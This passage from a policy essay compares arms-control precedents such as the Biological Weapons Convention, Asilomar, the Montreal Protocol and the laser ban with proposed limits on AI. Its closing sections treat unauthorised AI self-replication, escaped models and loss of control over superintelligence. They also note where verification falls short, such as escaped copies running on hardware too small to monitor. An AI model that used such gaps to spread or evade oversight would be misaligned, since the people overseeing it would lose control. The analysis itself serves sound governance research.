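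The United States had seemed to change course in September 2025, when President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Responsible Statecraft reported that a Kremlin spokesman called the idea "brilliant". The proposal produced very little. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that American officials submitted no working paper and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. The under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification itself only in his last paragraph, where he did not mention AI.

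Software could help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers and trade records. But it cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out.

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the convention deserves more credit than it usually gets, because biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared and he believes the treaty played a major part in this. The treaty probably helped make the weapons disreputable, but most governments also had little use for them. The Soviet case shows that the treaty could not restrain, or even expose, a powerful state that wanted them.

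### The Asilomar conference

While diplomats were completing the BWC, biologists were learning to splice genes. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off.

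In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second was inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those linked to cancer. The moratorium was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows, scientists observed it.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace it. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene, while high-risk work needed sealed rooms with filtered air. As a further safeguard, the biologist Sydney Brenner championed using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone a few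 experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound the laboratories it funded, while companies complied voluntarily. The NIH could withdraw grants, but it depended on scientists to report themselves or each other. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for genes the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the results, and the public learned of the breach months later from a journalist.

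The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine gene splicing. Scientists had found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. In one set of experiments, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, although the virus itself infects mice easily. The early fears had been exaggerated, at least for this kind of work, and the limits had delayed it by a few years.

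The conference succeeded partly because the organisers confined it to laboratory safety and left out biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings. Participants could therefore treat the danger as an accident that everyone present wanted to avoid. Soviet scientists attended as their government was starting to apply the same techniques to weapons. Better containment does not stop a laboratory from deliberately making a dangerous germ.

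The public had no vote on these limits either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents reviewed them. The panel eventually upheld the scientists' judgement and let the work proceed with a few extra precautions, but the residents had reason to object that researchers had set the limits on their own work.

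### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about them in 1974. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
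- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to begin again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Manufacturers disputed this prediction, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had finished analysing the flight data that tied the loss to chlorine. The protocol's limits were precautionary, though its supporters already had a great deal of evidence.

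The protocol at first required industrial countries only to cut their consumption of five CFCs to half of the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Parties agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could do this quickly because the protocol lets them tighten targets for chemicals already on its list without a new treaty. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most industrial countries can make the change, which binds even those that voted against it. The parties have always reached consensus. Adding a new chemical is slower because each state has to ratify the amendment.

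The protocol also penalized countries that did not join. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from them, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them, so a non-member risked losing both its suppliers and its customers. Developing countries with low CFC consumption received ten extra years to meet the targets. China and India still held back until 1990, when richer parties created a fund to pay the costs of conversion, and both joined within two years.

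Substitutes made it much easier to restrict CFCs. Many spray cans could use other gases, and DuPont, the largest producer, earned only a small part of its revenue from CFCs. But substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators were not ready in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have alternatives in about five years if the market justified the cost. The protocol created that market, so the availability of substitutes was partly a result of the agreement as well as a cause of it.

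### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam. Parties had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and the protocol banned nearly all new production worldwide from 2010. It has no natural source and survives in the air for about 52 years on average, so scientists can estimate emissions from its concentration:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ 52)

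With no emissions, the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would fall by about 2 per cent a year. The real decline was slower because old foam still leaks the chemical, but it should have sped up as the foam ran out. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had instead slowed, from about 2.1 parts per trillion a year before 2012 to 1.0. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

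Their measurements pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan, along with wind records, to trace much of the increase to Shandong and Hebei provinces. China stepped up inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back sharply.

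Scientists did not need China's permission to make these measurements, but they did need monitoring stations downwind, which many parts of the world lack. About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first report of it. The method worked because CFC-11 was made for use in products that leak it, and would not have detected CFC-11 kept in a sealed container.

### How the three limits compare

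| | Who had to agree | How breaches came to light | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments, above all the two superpowers | Defectors, and an outbreak that the Soviet government explained away | Amendments bind only the states that accept them; the working group needs consensus |
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Biologists, then one funding agency | Colleagues and journalists | The agency revises its guidelines |
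| Montreal Protocol | Governments, with a few large manufacturers | Air measurements, then investigators on the ground | A qualified majority can tighten existing targets for everyone |

The NIH loosened its guidelines when experiments proved reassuring, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened their controls when damage to the ozone layer looked worse than expected. Because they could change their rules, both groups could start before knowing how strict the rules should be. Members of the BWC can update their understanding of the treaty at review conferences, but its purpose-based ban rarely needs updating. They have had no way to check compliance since 1972, and any one of them can block the working group from recommending one.

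The treaties also differ in what happens to a government that admits a breach. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its exports and helped to pay for closing its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. A government can accept those terms as the consequence of admitting a breach. When Yeltsin admitted to the biological programme in 1992, the BWC had no procedure for dismantling it and no organisation to send, so Britain and the United States had to negotiate access themselves.

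## Whether the precedents apply to AI

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch asked CCW delegates to treat the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons before any army used them in war. That same month the American law professor Rebecca Crootof replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that the two kinds of weapon have little in common.

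### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch pointed out that critics of blinding lasers and autonomous weapons had raised the same concerns, some of them moral. The Martens clause, adopted at the Hague conference of 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers their case. The European Parliament had used these phrases to condemn deliberate blinding, and Human Rights Watch thought they applied equally to a machine that selects whom to kill.

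A more practical concern was that the weapons would spread. In 1995 the ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Its experts had expected rich countries to keep such lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. This prospect helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had them. In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers made a similar prediction about autonomous weapons, saying that they need no rare materials and could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Human Rights Watch also denied that a ban would hold back useful technology. Armies still guide bombs with lasers, and surgeons use them to correct eyesight.

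Crootof combined her own study of past weapon bans with a similar one by another legal scholar, Sean Watts, to list twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon works poorly, if armies have other ways of doing the same job, and if no army has adopted it yet. It also helps if people understand the weapon's effects, if the law already covers something similar, and if the weapon is unlikely to disrupt society or the military balance. A ban is also more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, harms people indiscriminately and alarms the public. The remaining features are that states are committed to the ban, its scope is clear and narrow, and violations are detectable.

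Blinding lasers had many of these features. For example, armies could temporarily dazzle enemies instead of blinding them, and governments knew exactly what they were giving up. Autonomous weapons had only one of these features, a public campaign against them. They can react faster than people and operate where people would die, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a soldier or software chose the target.

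Human Rights Watch conceded that lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof objected that Human Rights Watch had not considered in its memorandum how this difference would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. She is right that the urgency of a ban does not make governments willing to accept it, and armies may well be most reluctant to give up the weapons most worth banning.

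Her list is still only a rough guide. "Sufficient state commitment" comes close to describing a successful ban rather than explaining one. Most governments also agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, although armies had relied on them for decades. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, so the ban is weak evidence that major powers will give up a weapon they value.

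### The talks on autonomous weapons

Events since 2015 have mostly supported Crootof. CCW members had discussed autonomous weapons for eight years when the United States, Japan and others blocked any move towards binding rules at the December 2021 review conference, The Japan Times (2021) reported. By August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) was calling the weapons "already a reality". Support for a treaty still grew, and by September 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, wanted to begin negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

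Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on legal rules for AI weapons before the November 2026 review conference. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Lex International and is not neutral, a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, supporters gradually gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument that might be only partly binding. At 2:00 a.m. on the last day, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone from the draft by 3:30 a.m.

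The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The laser protocol passed in the same forum under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the failure. The United States dropped its opposition to the laser protocol partly because its own forces had the most to lose from the weapon. Neither Russia nor the United States has concluded that its forces have the most to lose from autonomous weapons. Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as campaigners against landmines did. They could probably get one, but it would not bind Russia or the United States,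 the two governments that weakened this text.

### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre separate two questions that Crootof's list mixes: whether governments want a limit, and whether they could make it work. The first depends on how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. The second depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can obey it and check on each other, and how many have to join. Governments have banned chemical weapons worldwide but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons give their owners political power that nothing else does.

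Some limits fail even though governments want them. Britain and Germany began the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. A limit is fragile if someone can break it by accident. This is a serious problem for AI because developers cannot fully predict what their systems will do.

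Lamberth and Scharre think that banning all military AI would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation, but they see more hope in limiting particular uses. One of their examples, the ban on poison gas before the First World War, illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. States had banned the gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so the rules technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

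### Maas on technologies that nobody built

In 2019, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear arms control. Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised groups of experts can push governments towards agreements. But complex systems sometimes fail in ways their operators cannot foresee, so a promise of "meaningful human control" offers less protection than it seems. That year he also warned against regulating technologies that people wrongly think are imminent.

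In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas discusses technological restraint, his term for a decision not to develop, or not to deploy, a technology that could be pursued. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft and "death dust", a radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas says his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more study.

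He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that armies built, while abandoned projects get only brief mentions or leave no public record. When people do hear of one, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

Governments often abandon projects because they are impractical or no longer needed. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect their crews, and long-range missiles made them unnecessary. Finding more projects like this would not show that governments give up things they want. Suppose historians know of ten workable weapons, two of which governments gave up, and then discover 30 more abandoned projects, of which only two could have worked. The rate of restraint rises from 2 in 10 to 4 in 12, but counting all 30 would put it at 32 in 40. Forgotten projects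 may also be less workable than average, since officials have less reason to record an idea that looks hopeless.

Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He attributes the end of others to infighting, public pressure, treaty commitments or concern about the risks. His claim that treaties ended the Vietnam-era weather programmes is doubtful, because the United States stopped its rainmaking in 1972, five years before ENMOD opened for signature.

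The abandoned nuclear programmes are his best evidence, because everyone knew the bomb worked and many governments wanted it. But those governments gave up a weapon that other states kept, and some of them relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. An agreement not to build uncontrollable AI would need every leading developer to refrain, including the most advanced one.

Maas is cautious about applying the precedents to AI. He finds that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work with an uncertain reward and no products to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weak or absent in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. He therefore presents restraint as a backup strategy, and suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties to ways of changing officials' perceptions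 or redirecting investment in hardware.

### Early laws that fail

Some international relations scholars argue that an early law can be useful even if states break it or let it lapse, because later negotiators can build on it.

Their best example is the explosive bullet. In 1868 nineteen states agreed in the St Petersburg Declaration not to use small exploding projectiles. Britain insisted on limiting the rule to wars between the parties, which left it free to use such bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s, near Calcutta, it began making "dum-dum" bullets, which expanded inside the body instead of exploding. The declaration did not mention expanding bullets, but at the Hague conference of 1899 other delegations argued that they were much the same as exploding ones and banned them. Some of these delegations mainly wanted to deprive Britain of an advantage. Britain accepted the ban in 1907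 because it was worried about its reputation.

Regulating bombing from the air took far longer. After the 1899 moratorium on dropping explosives from balloons had lapsed, jurists drafted rules in 1923 against bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Governments never adopted these rules, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned air raids on Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it considered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not agree on formal rules for air attacks until 1977.

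The case of bullets is good evidence that one ban can make the next easier. The history of bombing is weaker evidence, since the destruction of so many cities might have led to the 1977 rules without any earlier drafts. Those rules also took 78 years to achieve. A process this slow could still do some good for autonomous weapons, which armies will go on using and adapting, and the definitions that CCW delegates have argued over may reappear in a later treaty. It is much less reassuring for an AI system that nobody can shut down, because there might be no chance to improve the law afterwards.

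### The list applied to self-replication

Autonomous weapons are a hard case for a ban, and some AI red lines may be easier. One proposed red line would forbid AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. Crootof wrote about weapons and did not consider this proposal, so the judgements in the last column below are not hers.

| Feature that helps a ban | Autonomous weapons, following Crootof | Unauthorised self-replication |
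|---|---|---|
| It is ineffective | No | Yes: copies outside their owner's control are of little use to the owner |
| Other means exist | No, where people are too slow or would die | Yes: the owner can start more copies itself |
| Its effects are familiar | No | Partly: computer worms copy themselves, but they do not make plans |
| The law covers something similar | No | Partly: many countries punish people who release worms |
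| It is unlikely to cause disruption | No | No |
| Armies have not adopted it | No | Yes, as far as is publicly known |
| It causes needless suffering | Not necessarily | Not relevant |
| It is indiscriminate | Not necessarily | Yes: copies could spread to any vulnerable computer |
| The public is alarmed | Yes | Yes: campaigners already want a ban |
| States are committed | No | No |
| The ban is clear and narrow | No | Partly: "copying" is clear, but "authorisation" is not |
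| Violations are detectable | No | No, at least until copies have spread |

Self-replication is a much better candidate for preemptive arms control than autonomous weapons, with five clear advantages instead of one. The main reason is that a company or army can get nearly all the benefits of copying a model without letting the model copy itself.

However, the word "unauthorised" leaves a large gap. An intelligence agency could order an AI system to spread through an enemy's networks, and those copies would be authorised. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, also reached computers far from Iran. An AI system released in the same way might be much harder to stop. Closing the gap would mean banning authorised replication as well, which intelligence agencies would probably resist.

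A state could also break this rule by accident, like the German bombers over London. If a model escapes from a laboratory, other governments may doubt that it was an accident.

### A shared interest in keeping control

Crootof's list assumes that a government that builds a weapon can use it. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, say this assumption fails. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that governments that understood the danger would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for their own lives.

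A simple calculation shows how much depends on what governments believe. Suppose a government would gain *B* from building such a system first and keeping control of it, and would lose *L* if control failed. If it puts the probability of failure at *p*, it expects to come out ahead when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*).

If failure would lose ten times as much as success would gain, a government has reason to hold back only if it thinks the chance of failure is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Campaigners think failure is almost certain and would mean losing everything, so to them it is obvious that governments should hold back. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent would have reason to do so only if it thought the loss would be more than about 50 times the gain.

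The calculation also assumes that nobody else will build the system. If a rival will build it anyway, a government cannot avoid the danger by holding back, and even one that fears the system may prefer to build it first. An agreement removes this reason to race only if each side can verify that the other is complying.

This interest resembles the American motive for supporting the laser ban. But blinding lasers were a separate product, so armies could give them up and keep their laser rangefinders. Developers approach superintelligence by building more capable models that they can sell and armies can use, and nobody knows which step would be the dangerous one. Governments that all fear losing control can therefore still disagree about where to stop.

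### Monitoring computing power

Lamberth and Scharre describe several ways to verify limits on AI. States could restrict features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones. They could also regulate how machines behave in public, such as how close an unmanned ship may come to other vessels. Neither method would reveal whether AI has a role in launching nuclear weapons. Inspectors could examine the software, but a government could change it as soon as they left.

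Hardware is more promising. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks, and only a few countries control key steps in making those chips. Authorities could track the chips and limit large training runs. This might work even if some chips were smuggled, because a few would not be enough to train an advanced model. UN inspectors in Iraq used a similar method when they traced purchases of nutrients for growing bacteria.

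In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track chips and check what their owners use them for. The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The researchers believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments introduced it today, but admit that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. A 2025 version also acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

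A fixed cap on computing power would become less effective as AI advanced. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, after three years the cap would allow models that had originally needed 16 times as much computing power as it permitted. The parties would have to keep lowering it, as the Montreal Protocol allows its members to do with targets for existing chemicals. If every change needed consensus, as in the CCW, one government could let the cap become useless by blocking updates.

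Monitoring chips would also be less useful for enforcing a ban on self-replication than for enforcing a cap on training. Lamberth and Scharre point out that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. An escaped copy might therefore run on machines too small to monitor. To verify that a model will not copy itself, inspectors would have to test the model and then make sure nobody altered it. Devices that continuously monitor software might do this, but they need further development and could expose secrets to a rival. Fear of exposing secrets also helped to defeat the verification protocol for biological weapons in 2001.
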